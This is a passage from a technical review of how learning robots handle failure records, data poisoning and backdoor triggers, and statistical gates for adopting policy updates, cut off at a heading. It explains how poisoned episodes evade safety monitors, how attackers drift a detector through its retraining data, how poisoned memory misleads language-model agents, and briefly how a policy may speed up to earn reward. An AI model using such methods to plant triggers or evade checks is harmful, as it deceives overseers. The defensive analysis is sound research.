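A safety label based on outcomes would work less well. Suppose half of the restaurant arm's approaches are fast and half are slow, and an approach is labelled bad only when it causes a collision. The 80% of fast approaches that avoid a collision count as good, as do all the slow ones. With β at 1, asking for good actions lowers the share of fast approaches only from 50% to 44%. With β at 10, it falls to about 10%. A label based on the movement itself, which marked every fast approach near a hand as bad, would do much better. RECAP's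 own indicator could even favour fast approaches, because the ones that work save time.

Labels can also be too coarse. In *World Models Dream of Success*, all the failed runs collected continued to the 300-step limit, so their length doesn't show when the decisive mistake happened. *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) judges each subgoal separately. If the arm picks up a glass correctly and later drops it, the software can keep the pickup as guidance and store the drop as something to avoid in similar conditions. It does not treat a subgoal as failed merely because nobody could confirm that it succeeded. With this memory, success rates on two household benchmarks rose from 50.0% to 68.0% and from 54.7% to 68.3%. The memory guides a planner without changing network weights, so it avoids some of the difficulties of training on failures.

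### Can labelled failures still affect behaviour?

Keeping failures in the training data may seem risky because a wrong label could teach the policy to collide. Adding data also doesn't always help. Luo and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mirchandani and colleagues in which data that robots collected autonomously often brought modest gains that levelled off and could reverse.

But deletion depends on the same judgement. Suppose the detector that caught 18 of the 20 collisions labels records instead of deleting them. It labels 18 collisions as bad and 2 as good. The records labelled good are the same 82 that deletion would have kept, so the policy gets no more bad examples presented as good than it would after deletion. A safety critic trained on the labels would estimate the collision rate at 18%, which is much closer to the true 20% than the 2.4% found in the data after deletion.

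Labelling adds the risk that the policy gives too little weight to the label. If every recorded approach to a guest in a wheelchair ended badly, the policy has no good example for that situation. It may then produce something close to the bad actions even when given the label for a good one. An action filter would still be necessary in such cases.

In Motus2 and XPACE, the network that learns to predict failures also supplies the features from which the robot chooses its actions. Training on failures could therefore also change those actions through the shared weights, even though no failed action is ever a training target. This training might help by making the features more sensitive to contact, or it might do harm. XPACE's test of the recovery data doesn't settle this, because the policies before and after both come from a network that had already trained on failures. The PushT experiment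 doesn't settle it either, because it tested a policy that imitates failures directly. A suitable test would be to train the same shared network with and without the failures, then count how often each policy proposes an unsafe action in simulation, with the filter recording but not intervening.

### Which learner needs which records

| Learner | What to do with a recorded collision |
|---|---|
| Imitation policy | Leave out the actions that led to it, and similar risky actions that ended well; keep a good recovery |
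| Policy with quality labels | Keep it, with a label that judges the movement as well as the outcome |
| Reward critic | Keep the whole sequence, with a penalty for the collision |
| Safety critic | Keep it and sample it often, with weights that restore the true rate |
| World model | Keep it as a record of what the action caused |

Deletion is still right for a false record that nobody can correct. If the camera froze and the log shows the falling glass as stationary, the record misleads every learner in the table. Deletion also makes sense when the only learner is an imitation policy that cannot use labels, provided the gate removes risky movements and not just unlucky outcomes.

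If engineers must delete records that a critic would otherwise use, they do less damage by choosing them by situation and action than by outcome. Suppose 18 of 100 fast approaches ended in collisions. Deleting only the collisions leaves the critic with 82 records that make fast approaches look safe. If engineers delete all 100 instead, the critic has no evidence about fast approaches, and a conservative critic treats unfamiliar actions as risky.

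Refused records can usually be quarantined, as in Zhou and Miao's EWAM. That system uses them only for diagnosis, but a critic or world model could train on them while the policy does not. If storage limits or privacy rule out keeping the recordings, the robot can still count how many it deleted for each kind of movement and outcome. Engineers could then still calculate, for example, that 20 of 100 fast approaches ended in a collision.

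## Corrupted and deliberately planted data

How hard it is to detect a false record depends on where the error came from. A sensor fault, such as a frozen camera, usually produces data that conflicts with the robot's other sensors. A wrong label leaves fewer signs. If the restaurant arm's success checker passes a cracked glass, the images and force readings are accurate and only the label is wrong. In deliberate poisoning, an attacker chooses records for their effect on the trained policy, and can also choose them to pass the gate.

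Whatever the cause, the damage from a bad record can compound while the record stays in the replay buffer. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) makes this point about detectors of network attacks.

### How little poisoned data it takes

Poisoning can make a robot perform worse all the time, or only when a trigger appears. The trigger may be an object on the table, a word in the instruction, or both together, as in *AttackVLA* (2025).

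Suppose three of the restaurant arm's 300 training episodes show a yellow napkin, and in all three the arm puts a knife down beside a guest. No other episode includes a yellow napkin, so nothing in the data contradicts the planted behaviour. The arm still learns to clear tables normally from the other 297 episodes.

Several recent tests used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a low-cost arm to place a Lego brick and added training episodes that paired a nonsense word with a fixed pose. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, planted episodes in which the robot ignored its instruction and put the trigger object on a plate. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, used a simpler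 policy without language and chose common workshop objects as triggers for dropping a part.

| Test | Poisoned data | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera, real arm | 3 of 323 episodes (0.9%) | No successes in 90 trials | About 50% success, as before |
| Zhang and colleagues, two real arms | 5 episodes (10%) | Planted behaviour in 36 of 40 trials | Success in 37 of 40 trials |
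| Huang and colleagues, simulation | 1% | Attacker's task completed in 78.2% of trials | Success 3.8 points lower on average |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm | 2 episodes per 200 clean ones (1%) | Attacker's task completed in 46 of 80 trials | 60.0% success, compared with 62.5% |

Bühler and Schutera also tried a single poisoned episode, after which the arm succeeded in 6.7% of trials with the nonsense word. The word alone had already lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate to 27.8%, so the poisoned episode accounts for the fall from 27.8% to 6.7%, not the whole fall from 50%.

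Huang and colleagues' attacker contributed data, optimised the trigger's appearance and controlled how the training program used the poisoned records. Simpler attacks, which mixed poisoned records into ordinary training, completed the attacker's task in at most 15.5% of trials on average. But under one of these attacks, robots failed their original task about 80% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 13% for unpoisoned models. So someone who can only contribute data may find it much easier to make a robot fail than to make it do a task they chose.

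Evidence from physical robots is still limited. Most of the attacks in the tables of the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) ran only in simulation, and the survey lists few defences.

### Why a planted episode passes the gate

An industrial arm's controller stops movements that exceed its limits on speed, torque or contact force, so a planted behaviour only works if it stays within those limits. Zhang and colleagues point out that safety monitors that check the same limits will therefore accept it. Their examples of such behaviour include inserting a battery the wrong way round and putting an object in the wrong container.

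In the yellow napkin episodes, the arm might take a short path and set a steak knife down slowly, gently and steadily beside a child's chair. It touches nobody and the safety cost is 0 throughout, so a gate that checks for violations, high forces or failed placements would admit the episode. *TMT* (2026) shows a similar attack on a real robot. The robot was told to put a carrot in a pot, but picked up a knife instead when an eggplant was in view.

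A gate could catch these episodes by comparing the instruction with the object the arm moved. That check would miss poisoning that leaves every action correct, the kind that *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studies in imitation learning. For example, an attacker could add a small mark to the camera images in real recordings of a robot moving fast through an empty dining room. The speed suits the empty room, but the policy may learn to move fast whenever the mark appears, including when guests are present. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the arm's starting pose, so there is no strange object or mark to find.

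Testing the retrained policy has the same weakness, because it behaves normally unless the test happens to include the trigger.

### Provenance, outliers and independent sensors

A provenance check establishes which robot or person produced a record and whether anybody has changed it since. With signed logs, each robot holds a secret key. After each episode, its software computes a fingerprint of the record and signs it with the key. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if any image, action or label changes. Before admitting a record, the gate recomputes the fingerprint and verifies the signature. If each record includes the previous record's fingerprint, the gate can also detect a missing episode.

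This would expose the mark added to stored images, but not a sensor tampered with before the robot signed the log, or a guest who staged an incident in front of the arm.

Provenance matters most when developers train on other people's data. Bühler and Schutera cite a count of 481 community datasets on LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform, with 22,900 episodes in total. Poisoning one per cent of those episodes would mean corrupting about 230, but they leave open whether an attacker needs a fixed share or a fixed number. They cite Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 poisoned samples were enough to compromise language models of very different sizes. If robot policies behave the same way, adding clean data will not weaken an attack. Bühler and Schutera call for provenance checks but do not test any.

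If engineers discover a malicious contributor, they can trace that person's records the same way they trace records from a faulty success checker. Further training on clean data is a poor substitute for retraining without those records. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulated tests, 5,000 steps of clean training lowered the attacker's success rate only from 86.4% to 73.4%, and the normal success rate also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%.

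Developers who cannot inspect the training data can try to remove triggers while the robot runs. Zhang and colleagues' program erases suspicious regions of the camera image outside the task area. The robot then completed its task in all five trials with the trigger, compared with none after clean training. Their table also lists one successful attack in five, and they don't explain how both counts can be right. The method would miss a trigger on the glass itself. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a small image region that has an unusual effect inside the model, and masks it.

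An outlier test removes the records that differ most from the rest. It would probably catch Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes, which repeat one image and one joint position for their whole length. It would have more trouble catching a poisoned episode that shows a smooth pick-and-place movement. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates how much harm an attacker could do despite outlier removal. The estimated harm was small on two image datasets, but on a set of film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the classifier's error from 12% to 23%.

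Comparing independent sensors and holding a record when they disagree is a good defence against faults, but attackers are harder to catch this way. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, argue that an attacker can tamper with all the related sensors, because they usually have the same location, protection and supplier. Comparing sensors also doesn't expose a staged incident, because every sensor records it accurately.

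### Training with and without the record

Another approach is to measure what a record does to the policy. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) credits this test, called reject on negative impact, to Barreno and colleagues' work of 2010. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) describes the procedure. Engineers train one model on trusted data D and another on the same data plus the suspicious record z, then score both on held-out data. The gate refuses the record if

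S(D) − S(D + z) > τ,

where S is the held-out score and τ is the largest fall they will tolerate.

If training the restaurant arm's policy takes an hour, checking 10,000 episodes one at a time takes 10,001 hours of computing. Checking them in batches of 100 takes 101 hours, but refusing a batch also discards its good episodes.

Measuring the effect also takes a lot of work. Reliably detecting a fall in task success from 80% to 79% would take roughly 25,000 trials of each policy. Engineers could instead compare imitation error on held-out recordings, which takes much less work but is a weaker guide to what the arm will do.

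*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes a procedure for image classifiers that takes less computation: train once on everything, remove the suspicious examples, and train again. This only doubles the computation needed for training. It stopped the paper's own attack, but the paper predicts that future attacks will defeat it.

Even with unlimited computing, reject on negative impact can miss records that do harm only in combination. If τ is 1 percentage point and each of ten records lowers the score by 0.3 points, all ten pass, although together they might lower it by 3 points. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, built attacks on classifiers from examples that look ordinary individually but together change the decision about a chosen target.

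The test also misses harm that needs a trigger, unless the trigger is in the held-out data. Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned episodes left the success rate without the trigger, a nonsense word, at about 50%, so a held-out test that didn't include the word would not have flagged them. Adding the trigger to the test would solve this, but engineers would first have to know what it was.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* found that the test also rejected honest contributors whose data differed from the held-out set. If that set came from business lunches, useful records from a restaurant full of families could look harmful. *Dancing in the Dark* (2018) tried values of the tolerance τ from 0.5% to 5%, and the lower, stricter values removed attackers sooner but increased the effect of false rejections.

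*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to protect language-model agents, which are software, not robots. These agents save lessons from past tasks and retrieve them later, so a false lesson can mislead them without any retraining. For example, if an agent stored a note that routine cleanup means emptying the whole workspace, it would later delete files it should have kept.

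Chen and colleagues run an agent from the same saved state with the original lesson and with a version whose instructions they have neutralised. If an attack succeeds only with the original, they label the lesson an attack risk. If the agent completes its task only with the neutralised version, they label the lesson a task-failure risk. They train a network to predict both labels from the lesson's text and from a graph linking the lesson to the actions, observations and files it came from.

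When an agent retrieves a lesson, the network scores it for two risks before the agent can use it. If either score reaches a threshold, a language model rewrites the lesson and the network scores it again. The software withholds lessons that are still risky after a limited number of rewrites.

The network caught 69% to 76% of risky lessons while wrongly flagging 10% of harmless ones. In one test, the full system cut the attack success rate from 53.8% to 10.9% and raised task success from 33.1% to 69.5%. With the threshold at zero, the software withheld every lesson it assessed and no attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 11% to 13% of their tasks, less than they completed under attack with no defence.

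ExpGuard could suit robots that retrieve written lessons, such as the ball-pushing arm in Li and colleagues' work. It can't intercept a record that has already changed a policy's weights. The paired replays would also need a simulator, for the same reason as the comparisons in *RE-0*.

### How the gate's detector goes wrong

A gate's detector may need retraining as conditions change. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, a detector's catch rate fell from 99.8% to 94.5% as the attacks changed. Retraining the detector on its own labels worked well when it started with enough data and was updated often, but nobody was trying to corrupt those labels.

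Kravchik and colleagues used data from a small water-treatment plant to show how an attacker can corrupt a detector through its retraining data. The detector predicts the sensor readings and raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold. Only data that raise no alarm enter its retraining set. An attacker who controls one sensor can therefore shift its readings gradually, keeping the error below the threshold each time, until the detector accepts readings it would once have flagged.

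Suppose the restaurant arm's detector has learned that 0.3 m/s is normal near guests and flags anything more than 0.05 m/s faster. If each round of admitted data is 0.04 m/s faster than the last, and the detector fully adjusts each time, it will accept 1.0 m/s after 18 rounds. This could happen without an attacker if the policy gradually speeds up to earn more reward.

Kravchik and colleagues simulated seven attacks on the plant, and two of them needed only one or two false sequences at the normal threshold. Halving the threshold made the attacks harder and stopped some, though too low a threshold would cause false alarms. The attacker in these tests knew everything about the detector, so a less informed attacker might do worse.

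An attacker can also stop the robot from learning by provoking false blocks. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data of a safety classifier for language models, which made it reject up to 100% of harmless inputs of a chosen kind. Somebody could try the same on the restaurant arm by staging incidents around a wheelchair until the detector treated every wheelchair as a danger. The arm would then get no new training data on working safely around wheelchair users. Staff annoyed by the false blocks might also loosen the threshold, which would let more real hazards through.

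A reasonable defence is to test each new detector before using it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does this for language-model safety classifiers, using audited examples that were not used in training or calibration. It accepts an update only if the detector catches nearly as many harmful examples as before and blocks few additional harmless ones. For the restaurant arm, people could label a fixed set of episodes and keep it out of all training. Separate error rates for each situation would also help, since an attacker may target one small group. Comparing each detector with the original, as well as the previous version, would reveal a slow drift in what it accepts.

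## Testing an update before the robot adopts it

A robot can get worse even when every record in its training set is accurate and worth copying. Suppose the restaurant buys tall glasses, and waiters record a week of careful demonstrations with them. The same network controls all the arm's grasps, so training on tall glasses also changes how the arm picks up short ones. If the week's data include no short glasses, nothing corrects that change, and the arm may start dropping them.

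Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, produced this effect in a small simulation. They took a policy that had learned two pushing tasks and trained it on good demonstrations of eight more, one task at a time. Its final success rate averaged 28.1% across all ten tasks, compared with 31.4% for a policy that stopped learning after the first two. Success on a typical task fell by about 80 percentage points from its best level.

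Common training algorithms don't guarantee that an updated policy will be at least as good as the one it replaces. Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 how to guarantee an improvement by mixing a limited share of a new policy into the old one. Two popular algorithms, TRPO and PPO, build on that work but replace parts of it with approximations. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) concludes that TRPO can't be considered safe in this sense, and that PPO is even further from the original guarantee. Engineers therefore have to test a candidate policy to find out whether it is worse than the current one.

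### Adopting only above a lower bound

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh set out the basic rule, which they called high-confidence policy improvement, in 2015. A candidate policy replaces the current one only if a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance clears a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy with performance below ρ₋ is at most δ, where the user chooses both numbers.

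Suppose the restaurant arm's incumbent clears 80% of glasses, and the owner sets the threshold at that rate. If the candidate clears 86 of 100 glasses in a test, the 95% lower bound is about 80.3%, so the arm adopts it. If it clears 84, the bound is about 78%, so the arm keeps the incumbent even though the candidate is probably better.

The method can estimate a candidate's performance before the candidate has ever moved the robot, from episodes that the incumbent recorded. The technique is importance sampling, which gives more weight to episodes that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. For n episodes with returns G_i, the estimate is

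(1/n) · Σ_i G_i · Π_t [π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)].

The product includes every decision in an episode. If an action filter replaced an action, the program has to use the probabilities of the proposed action, because neither policy chose the replacement. This is another reason to store both actions.

Long episodes make the estimate unreliable. Suppose an episode has 50 decisions. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the incumbent to make each recorded choice, the episode gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.005. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that these weighted returns often have heavy upper tails, which makes confidence intervals hard to estimate.

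Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the bound. A concentration inequality holds for any returns within a known range but usually needs a lot of data. Student's t-test needs less, but it assumes the average return is roughly normally distributed. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the recorded episodes to see how much the average return varies. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on a reasonable assumption that may be false, as the t-test's does.

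The same test can protect people as well as performance if it measures safety cost. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* estimates a new policy's safety cost from the deployed policy's episodes, then uses a t-test to compute an upper bound on that cost before releasing the policy. For the restaurant arm, the engineer would want a lower bound on glasses cleared and an upper bound on touches.

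*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) adopts a candidate policy when the bootstrap lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. That estimate has no allowance for error, so if an unlucky sample makes it too low, the test could accept a candidate that is worse than the current policy.

Repeated testing also increases the chance of adopting a bad update. If the restaurant arm tests a candidate every night with δ at 5%, and every candidate is just below the threshold, it could adopt about 18 bad updates a year.

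### Keeping old behaviour where data are scarce

Another approach limits how the candidate may differ from the incumbent. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced one such method, SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. Where the count is below a minimum, the candidate must choose the action with the same probability as the incumbent. SPIBB can redistribute the remaining probability among the actions that meet the minimum.

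Suppose the restaurant arm's incumbent policy reaches for a glass beside a wheelchair from the left 60% of the time, from the right 30%, and from above 10%. The data contain 200 reaches from the left, 150 from the right and 4 from above, and the new policy can change how often it uses a direction only if the data contain at least 50 reaches from it. If reaching from the right looks best, the new policy can do that 90% of the time. It must still reach from above 10% of the time, because four records are too few.

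*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) restates the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

performance of the new policy ≥ performance of the old policy − ζ,

where ζ is a permitted loss. Finding the best policy under this condition is computationally intractable in general, so SPIBB solves an approximate version. A later variant, Soft-SPIBB, loosens the restriction on rarely recorded actions and found better policies in experiments.

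SPIBB avoids the multiplied weights of importance sampling, but it relies on a model of the environment estimated from the counts. Counting works when the robot returns to the same state many times, but two camera images of a restaurant table are never identical. An engineer would have to group similar situations, and a group that mixed tables with and without children could make the robot appear to have experience it lacks.

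SPIBB also keeps the incumbent policy's faults wherever data are scarce. It treats the records as complete, so it can't correct for collisions that an admission gate has deleted.

### Accept, reject or defer

A test can also fail by blocking every update. Ma and Wu focus on this error because such a test would still have a perfect record of avoiding harmful updates.

In their procedure, the candidate's success rate must be at least 5 percentage points above the incumbent's on the new task, and at most 5 points below a stored reference policy's on each old task. For each comparison, the program runs paired trials of the two policies from the same starting conditions. A pair scores +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the other policy succeeds, and 0 if the results match. The program uses these scores to compute lower and upper bounds on the difference in success rate. It accepts the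 candidate if every lower bound meets its threshold and rejects it if any upper bound is below its threshold. Otherwise, it defers the decision and keeps the incumbent. A retry requires new trials.

The number of trials depends heavily on how the program calculates the bounds. A standard range-based bound extends on each side of the measured difference by

√(2 · ln(2m/α) / n),

where m is the number of comparisons, α is the permitted chance of error for this attempt, and n is the number of pairs per comparison. The formula uses only the fact that each score lies between −1 and 1. With three comparisons and α at about 0.03, it takes 4,229 pairs per comparison to bring the margin down to 5 points. This is true even if the candidate behaves exactly like the reference on the old tasks and every score is 0.

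Ma and Wu's alternative separately bounds the share of pairs the candidate wins and the share it loses. If no pair disagrees, the lower bound on the difference is

−(1 − β^(1/n)),

where β is α/(4m), here about 0.0025. This needs only 117 pairs to stay within 5 points. The reason is easy to check. If the reference really won 5% of pairs, the chance of seeing no such pair in 117 would be 0.95¹¹⁷, which is also about 0.0025.

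Each pair takes two episodes, so the three comparisons need 25,374 episodes with the range-based bound and 702 with the paired one. At two minutes per episode, testing the restaurant arm would take 35 days with the first bound and just under 24 hours with the second. The 117 pairs per comparison are enough to show that an old skill hasn't changed, but proving an improvement on the new task can take more.

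To handle repeated testing, Ma and Wu make the permitted error shrink with each attempt t:

α_t = 6δ / (π²t²).

These values add up to at most δ over any number of attempts, so the chance of ever accepting a candidate that breaks the conditions is at most δ. However, later tests need more trials. By the eighth attempt, with ten comparisons, the paired bound requires at least 222 pairs per comparison and the range-based bound at least 8,519.

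### A valid test that stops most of the learning

Ma and Wu ran the procedure in 32 simulated runs of eight updates each. When every gate judged the same stream of 256 updates, the paired gate admitted none with 200 test episodes per stage, 81 with 2,000, and 229 with 20,000. The range-based gate admitted no updates in any of the three cases.

The next table shows the results when the gate's decisions affected later learning, with up to 2,000 test episodes per update. Replay means training on old and new demonstrations together.

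| Rule | Updates adopted | Final success across ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0% | 31.4% |
| New demonstrations only, no gate | 100% | 28.1% |
| Replay, no gate | 100% | 100% |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 31.4% |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 59.6% |

The paired gate stopped adopting updates early because it had too few test episodes. Each adopted task adds another comparison, so 2,000 episodes provide 333 pairs per comparison at the first update but only 166 after three adoptions. At that point, the formula requires at least 185 pairs to confirm that an old skill is unchanged. The gate could therefore adopt about three updates per run, or 96 in total, and it adopted 95.

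Ungated replay did better because its updates never damaged an old skill. Some updates (5.9%) failed the conditions, but only because they improved performance on the new task too little. The gate therefore had no serious harm to prevent, and it still delayed useful updates. Of the updates trained only on new demonstrations, 99.6% failed the conditions, most of them by damaging old skills. A gate is worth having only if harmful updates are common or serious enough that preventing them outweighs delaying useful ones.

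The simulation was simple. In each trial, the policy chose one number, the size of a push, and succeeded if the object's displacement was within 0.06 of the target. There were no cameras, contact forces or sequences of decisions. The program was given the identity of each task, and one of the four candidates at each update was designed to leave old tasks unchanged, which suits the paired test. A large network that shares its weights across tasks could change its behaviour in many more trials, and the paired test would then need far more than 117 pairs. The results show how a valid gate can stop learning, but not how often this would happen in a restaurant or whether replay would protect every old skill there.

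### Tests in a learned model

Testing a candidate inside a learned world model would require fewer physical trials. This worked well in Ma and Wu's main simulation, where a gate that used only a learned model adopted 87.1% of updates and reached 98.4% final success.

A second simulation showed how the approach can fail. The researchers fitted a straight-line model to small pushes, although the true displacement was a − 0.35a² for a push of size a. The line matched small pushes well but predicted too much movement for large ones. When a program used the model to pick the best of 256 candidates, the model overestimated the winner's success by about 41 percentage points. Drawing fresh simulated trials for every candidate didn't help, because the trials came from the same wrong model. When the true relationship was a straight line, the overestimate nearly disappeared.

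A world model could still rule out obviously poor candidates for the restaurant arm with little effort. The final decision would need trials on the arm itself, perhaps with a dummy hand on the table.

### Slow decline and early stopping

A test that compares each candidate only with its immediate predecessor can miss a series of small losses. If ten successive updates each lower success on short glasses by 4 points, each is within a 5-point margin, but the total loss is 40 points. A permanent reference from the first day can also miss large losses. Ma and Wu give the example of a skill that rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%, which is still within 5 points of where it started. They therefore replace a task's reference whenever the test shows, with the required confidence, that the new policy is at least as good. The reference can then rise but not fall, provided the task doesn't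 change.

Engineers can also spoil a valid test by checking the results as they come in. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), which describes an automated loop for improving robot policies, measured this effect in 200,000 simulated comparisons of two equally good policies. The program checked the results after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200, and could promote the candidate as soon as a standard paired test showed a significant advantage. It wrongly promoted the candidate in 16.1% of the comparisons, about three times the intended rate.

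Ma and Wu avoid this by fixing the number of trials in advance. Another solution is an "anytime-valid" test, whose error rate holds whenever someone stops it. In the same simulations, the loop's original gate was safe but often missed a real improvement of 8 points, and an anytime-valid version detected it more often. An anytime-valid test suits the restaurant because an owner will want to stop early if the candidate is obviously good or bad.

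Choosing among several candidates is also difficult, because the version that scores best may owe its score partly to luck and partly to the particular tasks used for selection. When the same project measured eight saved versions of a policy, one version scored highest on the selection tasks and another on the tasks held back for the final check.

### Champion against challenger

Many engineers use a simpler rule than a confidence bound. They replace the incumbent (the champion) with the candidate (the challenger) if the candidate does better on the same set of cases. Wei, Tan and colleagues tested this rule in *Scale and Selection* (2026) on a simulated robot arm controlled by a general-purpose coding model. Between rounds, a second copy of the model rewrote the first copy's harness, which is the instructions, tools and control rules around it. Neither copy's weights changed, so the updates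 were easier to inspect than a retrained policy.

When the program accepted every revision, success on the 100 training cases rose from 42% to 47% by the fifth round, then fell to 38% by the tenth. When it accepted a revision only if it succeeded in more of the 100 cases than the best version so far, success rose from 41% to 60% over 30 rounds. The program rejected 22 of the 30 revisions under this rule, many of which were much worse than the best version. On 100 trials with different tasks, the final accepted version scored 67%, compared with 51% for the original harness.

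The number of cases mattered a great deal. The table shows four separate 30-round experiments.

| Cases per round | Revisions adopted | Final score on those cases | Score on different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 2 | 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 8 | 60% | 67% |

With 10 cases, the champion reached the highest training score but was barely better than the original harness on new tasks. It had improved on a few particular cases. Small sets also produce many ties, which the rule treats as refusals.

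Luck explains part of the difference. Suppose the champion's true success rate is 50% and the challenger's is 40%. If the trials were independent, the challenger would still win about 25% of the time with 10 cases, but only about 7% of the time with 100. If the two policies were equally good, the challenger would replace the champion almost half the time, even with 100 independent cases. One such replacement does little harm, but over many rounds the rule lets through changes that nobody has shown to be useful, including changes that make the robot more dangerous without affecting its score.

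Wei and colleagues counted only task success. If the restaurant used the same rule, a challenger could become champion by clearing one more glass in 100 attempts while moving much closer to guests. Also requiring that the challenger's safety cost be no higher than the champion's would at least include that risk in the test.

### What happens when an update is bad on purpose

The experiments so far don't show how many harmful updates a gate would catch, because nobody knew in advance which updates were harmful. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) created known failures in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. They trained policies in simulation for a task in which two robot arms fit a peg into a hole. In each of four runs, they added random noise to the policy's weights at rounds 5, 8 and 11 of 13, which made 12 damaged candidates. Their project's action filter was inactive during this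 experiment.

They compared three rules, each in a separate group of runs. The first was to adopt every candidate. The second, an update gate, was to run the candidate and the incumbent for 30 new episodes each and adopt the candidate only if its average reward was within 10% of the incumbent's. The third was to adopt every candidate but restore the earlier policy if reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

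| Rule | Damaged candidates stopped or reversed | Average loss of reward when damage was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | None | 14.5% |
| Update gate | 12 of 12 stopped | None |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 reversed | 17.6% |

Qin and colleagues point out that their choice of noise level nearly guaranteed the gate's perfect score. They had set the noise so that the damage would be well above the 10% threshold, and the measured losses ranged from 16.0% to 36.4%.

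The gate also blocked 22.5% of the candidates that had received no added noise. The rate was 0% in two runs, 40% in another and 50% in the fourth. Some of the blocked candidates may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also damage a policy. Nobody checked, so the rate of false blocks is unknown. With only 30 episodes per policy, some blocks were probably due to chance.

Without a gate, the policy in the simulated peg task usually recovered after about one more round of training. In the restaurant, one round is a full day, so the robot would work a full day of service with a damaged policy.

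Rollback caught all three failures in three of the runs and none in the fourth, where the losses stayed within the 15% limit. It never reversed an undamaged update. Qin and colleagues then added different amounts of noise to the final policies. At moderate levels, up to 0.2 on their scale, rollback never triggered. It triggered in 5 of 12 tests at 0.35, and in 11 of 12 at 0.5, the level used in the main experiment. The rule worked as designed, since it ignores any loss below 15%.

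Losses within this tolerance can add up. If a policy loses 14% of its reward three times, with enough rounds in between for the median to adjust, its reward ends up 36% lower without triggering a rollback. The gate has a similar weakness, which Ma and Wu's stored references would address.

Rollback is still a useful second defence, since a gate's test can miss conditions that occur in service. But it depends on the old policy still being suitable. If the restaurant arm returns to last month's policy, it will run that policy with this month's gripper pads, so an engineer should test the policy again before relying on it.

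### Rare harm needs a different kind of evidence

All of these tests measure common events, such as completed tasks or average reward. Injuries should be rare, and a short test gives little evidence about rare events. The arm would need about 3,000 test episodes without a touch to show with 95% confidence that a candidate touches a guest in fewer than one episode in 1,000. At two minutes each, those episodes would take 100 hours for every update.

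The action filter has to stay on during the test, but it can hide a candidate's unsafe proposals. The test should therefore record how often the filter intervenes, and a sharp rise should count against the candidate even if the robot touched nobody.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, propose a method that avoids testing for one kind of harm by proving that an update can't cause it. They start with a policy that is safe on an old task and a function that labels each action in each state as safe or unsafe. Their program then looks for a range around every weight in the network such that any combination of weights within those ranges gives a safe policy. After each training step on a new task, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit:

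new weight = clip(trained weight, original weight − α, original weight + α),

where α is the permitted change for that weight.

The proof uses the fact that if a state has k safe actions and the policy gives them a total probability above k/(k + 1), the most likely action must be safe. If an unsafe action had the highest probability p, the k safe actions could have at most kp between them, and their total could not exceed k/(k + 1). With three safe actions out of four, for example, a total above 75% is enough. The program calculates the lowest total that any weights within the ranges could produce. It then makes the ranges as wide as possible while keeping that total above k/(k + 1) in every state where a mistake is possible.

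The tests used two grid worlds. In one, the robot had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and the new task moved the holes. After ordinary training on the new task, the policy chose a safe action in 88% of the old task's risky states, but only 10% of its complete trips in the old task were safe. A common method that discourages large changes to important weights raised these figures to 94% and 60%. SafeAdapt kept both at 100%, and all three methods learned the new task fully. On larger grids, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task.

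The guarantee is much stronger than a statistical test's, but it covers less than the restaurant would need. It requires a finite list of states and actions, and somebody must label every dangerous action in advance. The robot must also always take the action it rates highest, with no random exploration. The guarantee covers only the old task, not new hazards. The permitted ranges may contain no good policy for the new task, in which case the arm stays safe but doesn't learn the job. The method for bounding the network's outputs also becomes less precise in deeper networks, which narrows the ranges.

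### Updating the proof along with the controller

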